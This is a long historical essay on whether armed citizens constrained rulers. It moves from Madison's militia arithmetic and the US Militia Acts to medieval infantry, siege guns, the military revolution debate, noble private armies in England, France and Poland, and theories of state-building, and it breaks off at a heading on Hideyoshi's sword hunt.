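Critics of the proposed American Constitution feared that the federal government would raise a standing army and rule by force. In his reply, *The Federalist 46* (January 1788), James Madison reckoned that no country could maintain a standing army larger than one-hundredth of its population, or one twenty-fifth of the men able to bear arms. For the United States that meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. They would face "near half a million" militiamen with their own weapons and officers from among themselves.

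On those figures the militia would outnumber the army by at least about 17 to 1, so the two sides would be equal if each militiaman were about one-seventeenth as effective as a regular. If only one in ten turned out, each would have to be at least half as effective. Madison expected them to turn out because the state governments would organise them, and he relied on those governments at least as much as on weapons. He wrote that weapons alone might be enough to free the peoples of Europe, but that if they also had local governments of their own choosing, they would overturn every tyranny there.

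Congress passed two militia laws in May 1792, and Mount Vernon's *Militia Act of 1792* reproduces both. The second required every free, able-bodied white male citizen aged 18 to 44 to enrol. Each man had six months to provide himself with a musket, a bayonet, two spare flints, a knapsack and at least 24 cartridges, or with a rifle and its equipment. Creditors and tax collectors could not seize these arms and equipment. The law exempted many groups, including members of Congress, customs officers, stagecoach drivers who carried the mail and ferrymen on post roads.

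The Act set no penalty for failing to buy a gun, and many men came to musters without one. Congress acknowledged the problem in 1808, when it began spending $200,000 a year on arms for the militia. Militiamen also often fought badly. In 1812, New York militiamen refused to cross into Canada while regulars were losing a battle across the river. In 1814, militiamen broke at Bladensburg, outside Washington, and the British then burned the capital. The New York refusal was a military failure, but admirers of the militia might reasonably have approved of it, since it meant the government could not easily use citizens to conquer its neighbours.

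Militia service helped some men gain political rights. New York's constitution of 1821 gave the vote to white men who had served in the militia with the required arms in the year before the election, even if they paid no tax. Black men, whom the federal Militia Act of 1792 had left out of the militia, needed property worth $250 to vote.

The first of the two 1792 laws let the president call out the militia against an invasion or a rebellion. *Militia Act establishes conscription under federal law* (2009), from History.com, traces this power to Shays's Rebellion of 1786–87, an uprising in Massachusetts against taxes and debt prosecutions. Washington used it in 1794 against farmers in western Pennsylvania who violently resisted a tax on whiskey. About 7,000 of them, many from local militia companies, had gathered near Pittsburgh. Washington sent almost 13,000 militiamen from four states, which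 had to draft men because too few volunteered. The resistance collapsed before the militiamen arrived.

An elected Congress had passed the tax, so the Whiskey Rebellion was hardly resistance to the kind of tyranny Madison had in mind. It does show that militiamen would march against other armed citizens when the president ordered it, and that state governments would help him. In 1795 Congress made it easier for the president to call out the militia against a rebellion by dropping the rule that a judge must first certify that the courts and marshals could not enforce the law.

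Compulsory musters had lapsed in most states by the middle of the nineteenth century, and volunteer companies, which became known as the National Guard, took their place. A 1903 law repealed the long-ignored duty to own a musket, recognised the Guard as the country's organised militia and gave it federal money and weapons if it met the army's standards. A 1916 law made guardsmen swear obedience to the president as well as to their governor. In June 2025 Donald Trump took control of California's Guard over the objections of its governor, who sued.

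According to *Federalist No. 46*, a commentary on the website of the gun-rights scholar David Kopel, Madison was right for about a century and a half that Americans would never accept a large permanent army. The commentary also notes that the southern states' formal resistance to school desegregation ended when Congress cut off federal education money to segregated schools. Madison expected the state governments to lead the resistance to a federal tyrant, but he did not expect them to depend on federal money.

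### Why the militias declined

Longer wars did much to weaken citizen militias. Athenian campaigns in the sixth century BC usually lasted days or weeks, which a farmer could fit between sowing and harvest. By the 450s they lasted months, and some sieges went on for years. A man who is away that long needs wages, and after a few years he is effectively a professional soldier. The Americans tried to prevent this by limiting militia service to three months in any year, but this meant an army could lose its men in the middle of a campaign.

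Professional enemies made part-time service more dangerous, as Chaeronea, Montaperti and Prato showed. Amateurs can defend a country well enough while its neighbours also rely on amateurs. Once one neighbour has trained full-time soldiers, the others have to match them or find an ally who will. Scheidel found that long-lived city-state cultures regularly moved from citizen soldiers to professionals, as Carthage and the Dutch cities did.

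When citizens buy their own weapons, the size of the army also depends on how evenly wealth is distributed. If one landowner buys out ten farmers who could each afford armour, the land still produces as much grain, but it now supports one infantryman instead of ten. Many historians now doubt the older view that this left Rome short of soldiers in the second century BC. Devereaux suggests that Rome had more landless citizens because its population was growing and its supply of farmland was not. A state can avoid the problem by supplying the weapons itself, as Athens did for its young hoplites after Chaeronea, but then it also decides who gets them.

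Citizens who could afford it usually preferred to pay someone else to fight. Alexander Hamilton estimated in *Federalist No. 29* (Teaching American History text) that training the whole American militia properly would cost the country almost a million pounds a year in lost labour. A prosperous citizen who served also lost working time. During the American Civil War, the Union's draft law of 1863 let a man hire a substitute or, at first, pay the government $300 instead of serving. Each payment made sense for the person who made it, but when enough people paid, the republic had a hired army, and the citizens with the most to lose had no weapons or military experience.

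Switzerland largely escaped these pressures. The great powers recognised its neutrality in 1815 and it has fought no foreign war since, so it could keep periods of service short and its soldiers never had to face a professional army. Until the government banned this in 1859, young men who wanted a military career could serve foreign kings for pay, so the cantons did not need to keep a standing army for them. The state supplies the rifles, so a poor man can serve as easily as a rich one. A man who doesn't serve generally pays a tax of 3 percent of his income, but the state doesn't use the money to hire a substitute.

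The Swiss militia also lasted because it stopped being independent. It began as the separate forces of the cantons and became a federal conscript army whose members store some of their equipment at home. It is therefore a poor precedent for people who want citizens to be able to fight their government, but the Swiss seem content with it. In a 2013 referendum, 73 percent of voters rejected abolishing compulsory service.

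## Did gunpowder give power to common people or to kings?

Orwell thought the flintlock musket helped ordinary people overthrow kings, while historians since the eighteenth century have argued that cannon let kings subdue everyone else. Both could be right, because a musket and a train of siege guns differed enormously in price and in what they could destroy. But price is only part of the explanation, and commoners first beat knights with weapons that used no gunpowder.

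### Pikes and longbows

Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, uses the term "Infantry Revolution" for the decades when European foot soldiers learned to defeat armoured horsemen. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen with pikes and other pole weapons killed about a thousand French knights, helped greatly by swampy ground that trapped the horses. But at Laupen in 1339, Swiss infantry with no cavalry beat a larger army of infantry and cavalry on an open plain. At Crécy in 1346, English archers and dismounted men-at-arms destroyed a French army about three times the size of theirs.

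A knight's horses, armour and weapons cost about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century, more than a foot archer earned in ten years. In the early fifteenth century an archer could buy a bow, arrows, sword, helmet and body armour for £1 6s 8d, and a crossbowman could equip himself for as little as 15s 4d. The knight's costs were roughly 24 times the archer's and 42 times the crossbowman's. These ratios are only a guide because the prices are about 150 years apart, but no plausible change in prices would close the gap. Cheap equipment also widened the pool of recruits, and at Courtrai the county of Flanders fielded more men than the kingdom of France.

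Infantry made battles much bloodier. When about 900 knights fought at Brémule in 1119, only three died, because a captured knight was worth a ransom and the knights felt some fellowship with their opponents. Common soldiers could rarely pay a ransom and had little sympathy for knights. The Flemings took no prisoners at Courtrai, and the French killed some 6,000 Flemings at Cassel in 1328.

Rogers argues that success in battle also gave commoners political influence. The Flemish guilds, which organised the townsmen who fought at Courtrai, afterwards ran their own courts and finances. In England, the House of Commons is first recorded meeting separately from the lords in 1341, after a decade of victories by English bowmen. The Commons then began to grant new taxes only in return for concessions, and by 1351 they also controlled the taxes on wool.

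The Flemish case is convincing because the same guilds fought and governed. The English case is weaker. Rogers concedes that the king needed the Commons' money as much as he needed archers, and most members of the Commons came from the gentry. Rogers also points out that a man could vote in county elections if his land brought in 40 shillings a year, the same income that obliged him to own a bow. But Parliament introduced the voting requirement around 1430 to exclude poorer men who had been voting, so by then owning a bow hardly helped men win the vote.

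The revolt of 1381 shows more directly what armed commoners could get. The rebels were angry about three poll taxes in four years. They generally carried longbows, and their leader, Wat Tyler, had served in France. They got rid of the poll tax. Richard II also promised to free the serfs, but he revoked the promise within weeks, once Tyler was dead and the rebels had gone home. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts this kind of broken promise.

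French kings foresaw the danger of training commoners as archers. The longbow was cheap but hard to use. The average war bow probably took about 100 pounds of force to draw, so archers needed years of practice. Charles VI gave up a plan to train all his subjects when he realised that the archers, if they gathered, "would have been more powerful than the princes and nobles". Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, use this kind of fear to explain why France and Scotland kept the crossbow, although the longbow was better. A ruler who adopted the longbow had to train large numbers of ordinary men, and a rebellious noble could then recruit them.

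Allen and Leeson conclude that only England was politically stable enough to take the risk. That stability was relative, since the English deposed kings in 1327 and 1399. Still, if Allen and Leeson are right, English politics shaped the use of the longbow at least as much as the other way around.

### Siege guns

European armies were using guns by the 1330s, but the guns made little difference for about a century. In 1353 a small cannon cost 13s 4d, less than a crossbowman's equipment and a fifth of the price of a springald, a large mounted crossbow. Almost any town or lord could afford one, but it could not break a castle wall. Attackers needed many large guns. In 1409 the writer Christine de Pizan estimated that taking a strong fortress required 248 guns.

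Rogers places the Artillery Revolution in the 1420s to 1440s. Gunsmiths lengthened the barrels, which made the shot fly faster and more accurately and simplified loading. Loading had been so slow that when one gunner hit three targets in a day, people suspected a pact with the devil, and he had to go on a pilgrimage to Rome. Powder makers began forming gunpowder into grains, which made it stronger and kept its ingredients from separating in transport. Cheaper iron and more experienced smiths cut the price of a gun by about a third.

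Sieges that had lasted months now often ended in days or weeks. Rouen held out against the English for nearly six months in 1418 and 1419, until starvation rather than the English guns ended the siege. Château Gaillard also held out for six months, until the ropes for drawing water wore out. Harfleur resisted an English siege for over three months in 1440, but surrendered to the French in 1449 after a 17-day bombardment. At Blaye in 1451, the French brought down long stretches of the town wall in five days.

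These comparisons partly reflect who was attacking, because the French had a much stronger siege train than the English. Soldiers and townspeople may also have surrendered quickly because they expected the French to win. But Guienne, in the south-west, fell to the French within a year even though its people favoured the English.

Before these guns, a weak lord with a good castle could often defy a strong king. Pierre Dubois, a French royal lawyer of the early fourteenth century, wrote that a castle could hardly be taken within a year and that a siege cost more than the castle was worth. Stronger rulers therefore accepted poor settlements, but had no reason to once they could knock down the walls in a fortnight.

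Taxes paid for siege guns, and the guns helped governments collect more taxes. By 1442 the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows, lances and similar equipment. With its guns it could force a defiant province to submit, tax that province, and buy more guns to use against the next one. Rogers cites an estimate that the taxes of western European central governments doubled per person in real terms between 1450 and 1500. In Spain, Ferdinand and Isabella used about 180 siege guns to conquer the kingdom of Granada in ten years, although its strongholds had resisted their predecessors for centuries.

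McNeill adds in *The Age of Gunpowder Empires, 1450-1800* that a ruler could build an empire with siege guns only if his rivals did not have them. The best gun makers lived in the Low Countries, under the duke of Burgundy. In 1477 Duke Charles the Bold charged Swiss pikemen without waiting for his artillery and died on their pikes. The French king and the Habsburgs divided his lands, along with the guns and the people who made them. McNeill speculates that a single ruler who had controlled that region for a generation might have dominated western Europe.

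### Fortresses and drill

In 1500, a few years before Machiavelli's militia helped to subdue the city, the people of Pisa found a way to resist siege guns. Behind their stone wall they built a bank of earth, with a ditch in front where they had dug the soil. After Florentine cannon broke the wall, cannonballs sank into the earth and did little harm. By about 1520 engineers had turned this into a standard design, with low, thick walls, a wide ditch, and projecting bastions from which the defenders' guns could cover every approach. Historians often call the design the *trace italienne*. Parker, who made the term popular, admits in *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022) that he seems to have invented it by mistake.

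The new fortresses made conquest slow again. This helped some small states, but only rich ones, because the walls were very expensive and needed more guns than the attackers had. In *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, Peifer cites the Dutch, who held out against Spain for 80 years, as an example of a rebellious people who could resist a powerful monarchy. The Dutch had money, modern fortifications and allies. Villages in revolt had none of these, so the fortresses did far more to protect cities and princes from each other than to protect poor people from them.

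Handguns were much cheaper than fortresses, but commanders found that they worked best for men who drilled constantly. In December 1594 Willem Lodewijk, a commander in the Dutch army, sent his cousin Maurice a diagram of a new way to fire. The front rank of musketeers would shoot together, then march to the back to reload while the next rank fired. By the time the last rank had fired, the first would be ready again. In August 1595 the cousins drilled about 2,500 men in formation, and after that their soldiers practised daily.

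A farmer could own a musket, but he could not practise drill alone or leave his land every day to practise with others. In a 1955 lecture that introduced the phrase "military revolution" to historians, Michael Roberts built a theory of the modern state on that fact. As Black explains in *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, Roberts reasoned that drill required a permanent army of trained soldiers, which needed regular money, food and recruits, and that governments had to create new institutions to provide them. Roberts concluded that the modern art of war made the modern state both possible and necessary.

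### Did guns build the modern state?

Geoffrey Parker, the best-known defender of the idea that there was a military revolution, spreads it over a longer period than Roberts did. He now dates wall-breaking artillery to the 1430s, fortresses that could withstand it to the 1520s, larger field armies to the 1540s and musket volleys to the 1590s. He thinks each change provoked the next and that the combination mattered more than any one weapon.

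DeVries (1992) reviews the objections to Parker, including his own, in *Early modern military technology*. He and Bert Hall had accused Parker of technological determinism, the belief that inventions drive political change by themselves. Jeremy Black thought any revolution happened after 1660, when absolutist states enlarged their armies to keep up with their rivals. John Lynn argued that the French army grew because the population, the economy and the Bourbon kings' ambitions grew, and that fortresses became influential only later.

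The timing supports these critics. Peifer points out that rulers had begun to pay for standing forces before gunpowder transformed battles (Charles VII of France founded permanent royal companies in 1445), and that infantry had already weakened the knights. Kings also had no monopoly on guns, since the self-governing cities of Germany and Italy led the way in buying cannon for their own defence. Peter Lorge, a historian of Asian warfare, argues that China had large, bureaucratically organised infantry armies before it had true guns.

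The technological and financial explanations are largely compatible, however. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth, 2015) models two rulers who decide whether to centralise their taxes, which means buying off or fighting local lords. If money does little to win wars, more revenue mainly gives a neighbour more to steal, so the threat of war discourages rulers from raising it. If money wins wars, a ruler with a united country gains from taxing more heavily, while a ruler with a divided one may stop competing because he is likely to lose. Expensive guns, fortresses and permanent armies moved Europe from the first situation to the second.

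Gennaioli and Voth tested this on 374 battles and found that financial resources became more important for military success over time. Revenue gaps between European states also widened, as the model predicts. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to 5 percent in 1780, and by the end of the century Poland's neighbours had divided its territory. The battle data cannot show that guns made money more important, since population, trade and the supply of American silver were growing in the same period. But the growing importance of money does explain why war built up some states and ruined others that had access to much the same weapons.

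The Ottoman Empire is a useful comparison because it adopted those weapons early. In 1453 Sultan Mehmed II hired Christian gun founders to cast the cannon that broke the walls of Constantinople. By 1595, the year of the first Dutch mass drill, an Ottoman official was describing how the sultan's salaried infantry, the Janissaries, fired their muskets in ranks. In European terms, the empire had been through both the artillery and the drill stages of the military revolution.

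Muskets did not make the Ottoman state better at collecting taxes. Gennaioli and Voth compare taxes per head with local urban wages and find that between 1500 and 1780 this tax burden rose tenfold in England but fell slightly in the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman army and navy had about 140,000 men in 1550 and 150,000 in 1780, while England's forces nearly tripled. Muskets didn't make the sultan secure, either. The Janissaries deposed Osman II in 1622, and he was killed soon afterwards. But their power over the palace did not give ordinary subjects a general right to choose their rulers.

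Siege guns therefore favoured kings and sultans over lords and towns that relied on old walls, but in western Europe this advantage lasted less than a century. Guns and fortresses made war more expensive, and the states that could raise the money grew strongest, so the larger claim that gunpowder created the modern state is wrong.

### The levée en masse

In revolutionary France, mass armies with muskets did eventually coincide with political rights. On 23 August 1793 the National Convention, the elected assembly of the French Republic, decreed the *levée en masse*, which called the whole nation to war. Unmarried men aged 18 to 25 would fight, married men would forge weapons and carry supplies, and women would make tents and clothes and work in hospitals. A year later France had roughly 750,000 men under arms, about four times as many as Prussia had in 1780.

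The musket alone cannot explain why Frenchmen gained rights, because kings' armies had carried flintlock muskets since about 1700. Prussia's infantry were some of the best musketeers in Europe but could not vote. French soldiers differed in that many had stopped obeying the king before he could use them against the crowd.

In July 1789 Parisians took some 30,000 muskets from a royal store. They then attacked the Bastille, largely for its gunpowder, and it surrendered after mutinous royal guards arrived with cannon. Two years later, a new constitution still limited the vote to men who paid a tax worth three days' wages. On 10 August 1792, units of the National Guard, a citizen militia, joined volunteers from the provinces in storming the royal palace. The legislature suspended the king that day and soon dropped the tax requirement for electing its successor, the Convention, though women and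 servants still could not vote.

Most men therefore got the vote a year before the *levée*, through an armed revolt and not as a reward for mass service. The vote probably also helped make the *levée* possible, because a government that claimed to belong to all citizens could ask far more of them than a king could. The Convention had just approved a constitution giving nearly all men the vote when it called them up.

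Many still refused to serve. In March 1793 peasants in the Vendée, in western France, rebelled against an earlier draft, and the Republic killed tens of thousands of people while defeating them. Some women did want to serve. In 1792 more than 300 Parisian women had petitioned for the right to form their own unit of the National Guard, but the legislature did not grant their petition.

Most of the new soldiers did not bring their own muskets. The Convention set up workshops in Paris that were meant to produce 1,000 a day, and organised citizens to collect saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder, from their cellars. Ordinary workshops could make a flintlock, as Orwell said, but an army of this size needed a government to pay the workers, gather the powder and feed the men.

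Military service did earn some men a lasting claim to the vote. The French Convention suspended its democratic constitution in October 1793 without ever having used it. The constitution of 1795 brought back a tax test for voters but exempted any man who had fought in a campaign for the Republic. This exemption fits the exchange mechanism better than anything in 1792 or 1793, but the vote these men had earned was soon worth very little. In November 1799 soldiers with bayonets drove elected deputies out of their meeting hall, and General Napoleon Bonaparte took power.

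## How did kings take over the private armies of nobles?

Siege guns let kings knock down nobles' castles, but kings still depended on nobles for soldiers. A medieval king had few officials and usually no standing army, so he asked his nobles to bring men when he went to war. A noble could also use those men against a neighbour or the king. English and French kings took about two centuries to end this arrangement, and Polish kings never did.

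### How a private army worked

The knights Rogers describes from the eleventh to early fourteenth centuries owed military service in return for land. *The Legality of Bastard Feudalism* (McKelvie, 2012) explains that land was finite, so lords came to rely more on annual fees and favours. Victorian historians called this system "bastard feudalism" and thought it corrupt. Since the 1940s most historians have followed K. B. McFarlane, who saw it as a normal and often stable way to obtain service.

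Kings helped to create the nobles' private armies. The Past's *Clash of armour* describes how Edward III, in the fourteenth century, stopped relying on feudal obligation and instead signed contracts with leading nobles to supply troops. The nobles then built what were in effect private armies. A noble signed an *indenture* with each important follower, which bound the follower to serve in peace and war for a fee. The contract was written twice on one sheet, which was cut along a jagged line so that the halves would match. Humbler followers might get only the lord's protection and his *livery*, meaning his cloth, hood or badge.

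Protection often included *maintenance*, backing a follower's lawsuit whether or not he was in the right. In statutes of 1377, which the Ames Foundation reprints, Parliament complained that people who had seized land signed it over to great lords so that the rightful owners would not dare to sue. Men of small income also recruited followers by selling them hats. The buyers promised to support one another in every quarrel, "be they reasonable or unreasonable".

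Indentures commonly put the follower's duty to the king first, but this became hard to honour when lord and king fought each other. In October 1459 Andrew Trollope brought soldiers from Calais to join the Earl of Warwick's side against Henry VI. When he found he was facing the king in person, he changed sides overnight, and the rebel lords fled. Sir William Stanley's men, however, followed their lord against the king. At Bosworth in 1485 they stood aside for most of the battle, then attacked Richard III and made Henry Tudor king.

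### Statutes, fines and bonds in England

The first laws against private retinues followed complaints in the House of Commons. In 1390 Richard II allowed only great lords to hand out badges, and only to knights and esquires whom they had retained for life or who lived in their households. McKelvie found few prosecutions in the years that followed. Richard kept a force of Cheshire archers who, a chronicler wrote, beat and robbed his subjects without being punished. After Henry IV deposed him in 1399, Parliament restricted the king's badges too. Knights and esquires could at first wear them only in the king's presence.

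Edward IV went further in 1468, shortly after a feud in Derbyshire in which Lord Grey's men murdered a member of a rival family. His statute banned lords from retaining anyone by written contract, oath or promise, except household servants, officials and lawyers. The lord and the follower each owed 100 shillings for every month they broke the law, which was two and a half times the yearly income from land that a man needed to vote. An informer could start a case and keep half the fine. But the statute also exempted payments for "lawful service", and the Ames Foundation's editor asks whether that exception cancelled the rest. Lord Hastings, one of Edward's closest allies, continued to sign written contracts with followers.

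McKelvie found no livery cases between 1470 and 1476 and suggests that Edward relaxed enforcement of the statutes because he was planning to invade France and needed the lords to recruit men. Kings could hardly abolish private armies that they depended on in wartime, and this probably did more to preserve retaining than any weakness in the statutes.

Henry VII fought fewer foreign wars and enforced the laws against illegal livery and retaining far more often. McKelvie identified 334 cases between 1390 and about 1520, 148 of them from Henry's reign. Henry's statute of 1504 allowed royal councillors to question suspects and convict them without a jury. It also exempted lords with a royal licence, so it did not abolish private retinues. Sir Thomas Lovell, one of Henry's ministers, had 1,365 retained men in 1508.

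In 1507 a court fined Lord Bergavenny £70,650 for retaining 471 men in Kent. The fine, £5 per man per month for 30 months, exceeded the value of all his English estates, and Henry VII did not expect him to pay it. Henry used the debt to bargain, and barred Bergavenny from entering Kent and three neighbouring counties without permission. He also fined James Stanley, a bishop and a nephew of the man who had saved him at Bosworth, £145,610.

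Henry also made nobles and gentry sign bonds admitting a debt that he would not collect as long as they behaved. Sir Piers Edgecombe, for example, stood to lose 1,000 marks, or about £667, if he retained men illegally. This control cost Henry almost nothing and needed no army, but it depended on lords taking the courts seriously.

McKelvie warns against exaggerating the campaign. Even after 1504 there were only about eight or nine cases a year, and most involved gentry rather than great lords. Few offenders paid a fine, although many bought pardons. Henry VIII cancelled what Bergavenny still owed and took him to war in France in 1513. In 1516 Bergavenny was in trouble again for retaining more than 80 men.

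### The slow decline under the Tudors

Later Tudor rulers continued to license private retinues when they felt insecure. In April 1550, the year after serious risings, Edward VI's government issued 31 licences on one day, for more than 2,300 men. Elizabeth I issued only 25 in her whole reign. Two northern earls raised their tenants against her in 1569, but the revolt collapsed within weeks. According to McKelvie's later book, *Bastard Feudalism, English Society and the Law* (2020), she issued a proclamation against illegal retaining in 1572, partly in response to the disorder that followed the revolt. Her government also trained part of the county militia, which nobles commanded as royal appointees.

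The historian Lawrence Stone gave the best-known account of this decline in *The Crisis of the Aristocracy* (1965). He argued that nobles lost land, money and military power between 1558 and 1641. *1983 seminar paper on Lawrence Stone* (2024) summarises his view that even after nobles' incomes recovered, they depended more on jobs at court and could count less on their tenants' loyalty.

Stone's figures for noble wealth drew heavy criticism. A 1966 review in The New York Review of Books called some of his statistical appendices "more entertaining than conclusive" but praised his chapter on the decline of organised violence as brilliant. George Bernard, a historian of the Tudor nobility, rejects the idea of a general crisis and sees kings and nobles as partners in government. Nobles could well have lost their armies but stayed rich and influential. In 1601 the Earl of Essex, a famous general,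 tried to raise London against Elizabeth's ministers with about 300 followers and failed within a day. Under Charles I, Parliament repealed the 1468 statute.

### France

Charles VII of France hired the soldiers himself, which no English king of the time could afford to do. In 1439 he banned private companies of soldiers and forbade lords to collect the *taille*, the main direct tax, for themselves. Several great nobles rebelled the next year, with support from the king's son, and lost. A truce with England in 1444 left thousands of soldiers without pay. Many were already living by robbery, and peasants called them *écorcheurs*, or flayers.

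In 1445 Charles chose the captains and men he wanted to keep, pardoned many of the others and sent them home. He formed about 15 *compagnies d'ordonnance*, each with 100 "lances". A lance consisted of an armoured horseman, two archers and three attendants, so the companies had about 9,000 people in total. Charles paid them in peacetime as well as in war, using the taille, a tax he now collected every year without asking the Estates General, France's national assembly. Nobles commanded the companies and were largely exempt from the tax. Alexis de Tocqueville later blamed the nobles for letting the king tax everyone else as long as he spared them.

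The royal companies did not end private war. During the Wars of Religion (1562–98), families such as the Guises and the Condés raised armies again, and some royal captains followed them. Henry IV ended the fighting partly by paying leaders of the Catholic League more than 20 million livres to submit. In 1626 Louis XIII and his chief minister, Cardinal Richelieu, ordered the demolition of fortified castles that were not near the frontiers. In 1632 the Duke of Montmorency, governor of Languedoc, led a revolt against them in his province. Royal troops captured him, and he was beheaded.

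Nobles made their last large attempt to resist the crown in the *Fronde* (1648–53), a series of revolts during Louis XIV's childhood. Judges in Paris began it by opposing new taxes. The Prince of Condé, who had won major victories for France, then turned his regiments and his allies against the government. He had raised some of those regiments himself, and their officers owed him their careers. But the rebels were divided. The judges feared disorder, and the princes competed with each other. Marshal Turenne, who had rebelled in 1650, changed sides and commanded the royal army against Condé in 1652. Condé left to fight for Spain. Louis pardoned him in 1659 and gave him an army to command in 1668.

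Louis then made royal service more attractive than rebellion. His war ministers paid and inspected the troops and fixed the order of command, so that a regiment depended less on its colonel's generosity. The army grew to roughly 340,000 men in the 1690s, which created thousands of jobs for noble officers. Great nobles also competed for pensions and posts at Versailles, where the king could watch them. Historians such as William Beik add that provincial nobles kept a share of the taxes they helped to collect, so Louis succeeded partly by making a deal with them.

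### Armies for rent

After the era of private armies and before that of royal ones, rulers hired whole armies from businessmen. A ruler signed a contract with a colonel, who borrowed money, recruited a regiment and expected to make a profit. During the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), about 1,500 of these military entrepreneurs worked in the German lands.

Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, was the most successful of them. In 1625 he offered to raise an army for Emperor Ferdinand II, who had little money. Wallenstein and his banker advanced the funds, and his troops made towns pay "contributions" to avoid being plundered. The army reached about 100,000 men on paper. Ferdinand could not repay Wallenstein in cash and instead gave him the duchy of Mecklenburg, taken from its defeated dukes.

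Emperor Ferdinand dismissed Wallenstein in August 1630 under pressure from the German princes, although Sweden had invaded the month before. Ferdinand had to recall him at the end of 1631, after the Swedes won a crushing victory at Breitenfeld. In January 1634 nearly 50 senior officers signed a promise to stand by Wallenstein. The emperor secretly removed him from command and won over the leading generals. Most of the army obeyed the generals, and a few officers murdered Wallenstein that February. Ferdinand rewarded the loyal commanders with land from Wallenstein's estates. A military entrepreneur's officers were investors too, and they stayed with him only while he seemed more likely than the emperor to pay them.

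France gained a hired army more peacefully. In 1635 it agreed to pay Bernhard of Saxe-Weimar four million livres a year to keep 18,000 men in the field. When he died in 1639, his colonels entered French service. David Parrott argues in *The Business of War* (2012) that such contractors were often efficient, though historians used to treat them as a sign of weak government. He also argues that rulers kept using private money and suppliers long afterwards. But rulers gradually stopped letting the man who held an army's debts also command its loyalty.

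### Poland-Lithuania

Poland and Lithuania formed a single commonwealth in 1569. Its nobles, perhaps 6 to 8 percent of the population, elected the king and had a recognised right to resist him if he broke the law. The richest kept private armies. In 1666 Jerzy Lubomirski's rebels killed about 4,000 of the king's soldiers at Mątwy, which ended the king's hopes of reforming the constitution and choosing his successor in advance.

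The *liberum veto* protected the nobles even more thoroughly. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of the Sejm, the parliament, and cancel everything it had passed. If each of the roughly 170 deputies had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of blocking a session, independently of the others, the chance that none would do so would be 0.99 to the power of 170, or about 18 percent. Foreign governments could lower that chance by bribing a deputy to block the session. Only one Sejm passed any laws during the 30-year reign of Augustus III.

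In 1717 the Sejm, under Russian pressure, limited the army to 24,000 men. By 1740 Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to protect Poland's constitution, because the veto kept the country weak. They and Austria took large parts of it in 1772. Polish reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but a group of magnates asked Russia to restore the old freedoms, and Russian troops invaded. By 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest of Poland.

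The Polish nobles' weapons protected them from their king for two centuries, as believers in armed liberty would predict, but did not protect Poland. The country was also unlucky to have few natural frontiers and three expanding neighbours, and wars between 1648 and 1660 killed perhaps a quarter of its people. Armed nobles were probably less damaging than the veto that each member of parliament held. English kings also needed Parliament's consent to tax, but Parliament decided by majority, and after 1688 it paid for large armies and navies.

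### Elias and Tilly

In *The Civilizing Process* (1939), the sociologist Norbert Elias described a *monopoly mechanism*. When many lords of similar strength compete for land, the winners take what the losers had and then fight each other from a stronger position. If 64 equal lords fight in pairs, one is left after six rounds, even if a coin toss decides each war. Elias added that taxes and force support each other, because the ruler's soldiers collect the taxes that pay them. Later, the ruler needs so many officials to run his monopoly that it slowly stops being his private property.

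France fits this account well, since its kings absorbed one great duchy after another. Elias also explained that early kings kept losing what they had won because they paid their followers in land, and a follower with land needed the king less. Paying in money avoided this problem, but English lords also paid their retainers in money, so a money economy favoured the king only if he could raise more than they could. Elias's mechanism also requires that the losers cannot unite against the leader. Polish nobles did unite against their kings, and European states regularly formed alliances against the strongest of them, which is one reason no single ruler came to control all of Europe.

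In a 1985 essay, the sociologist Charles Tilly compared states to protection rackets. A racketeer creates a danger and charges people to reduce it, and Tilly thought rulers often did the same. He divided the work of states into four activities: fighting foreign rivals, eliminating rivals at home, protecting supporters and extracting the money to pay for the other three. Each activity tended to strengthen the others. Rulers needed taxes to fight wars and officials to collect the taxes, and they could then use the money and officials to disarm their lords.

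Charles VII's companies fit Tilly's account almost exactly, because war with England justified a tax that outlasted the war. Henry VII's reign does not, because he weakened his lords mainly through courts and debts, fought little foreign war and had no large standing army. Poland also does not fit, since it fought for most of the seventeenth century without building a strong state. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, a ruler with a divided country may give up competing when war becomes expensive, which explains Poland better than Tilly's account does. War helped kings take over private armies only when nobles preferred a share in the king's army to keeping their own.

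### What ordinary people gained and lost

Private armies oppressed people. In the 1590s Guy Eder de La Fontenelle, a minor noble who claimed to fight for the Catholic League, used a fortified island as a base to rob and kill Breton peasants. But a lord's badge also had some value to its wearer. In 1491 a commission in Surrey charged brewers, tailors, an innkeeper and a smith with wearing the Earl of Arundel's livery illegally. Other men wore a lord's livery without his permission or after he had dismissed them, probably because it frightened their neighbours or discouraged lawsuits.

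After the lords lost their armies, people's taxes depended on who got the soldiers. English villagers gained the most at first because no one got them. Their kings had almost no standing army until the 1640s. French peasants escaped the *écorcheurs* but paid for the royal army that replaced them, and in the 1630s Richelieu's government sent troops against peasants who rebelled over taxes. In Brandenburg, part of the later Prussian state, nobles agreed in 1653 to fund the ruler's army, and he confirmed their power over their serfs. Polish lords kept their weapons, but their serfs fared no better. The king had given up hearing most serfs' complaints in the sixteenth century, and many serfs worked several days a week on the lord's land without pay.

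Tenants also lost bargaining power, because a lord who no longer needed them to fight had less reason to keep their rents low. In England's far north, many tenants paid small fixed rents and had a duty to fight the Scots. When James VI of Scotland became king of England in 1603, that duty became pointless, and landlords began to argue that the low rents should end with it. James supported them in a proclamation of 1620. Tenants around Kendal, in Westmorland, fought the case in the royal court of Star Chamber, and in 1625 the judges ruled that they held their farms by custom, whether or not anyone still needed them as soldiers.

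## How did rulers disarm whole populations, and what followed?

The English and French kings who took over private armies made little effort to collect the weapons that ordinary people kept at home. The Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi is famous for his sword hunt, which did collect such weapons. Japanese farmers still had a great many weapons long afterward, although supporters and opponents of gun control both cite the hunt as the classic case of a disarmed people.

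Much of what people call disarmament was a milder measure, such as registration or selective licensing. Under registration, a government lists weapon owners but lets them keep their weapons. Under selective licensing, approved people keep their weapons and everyone else must give them up. Collecting a whole population's weapons is much harder, because officials have to find them first.

### Hideyoshi's sword hunt

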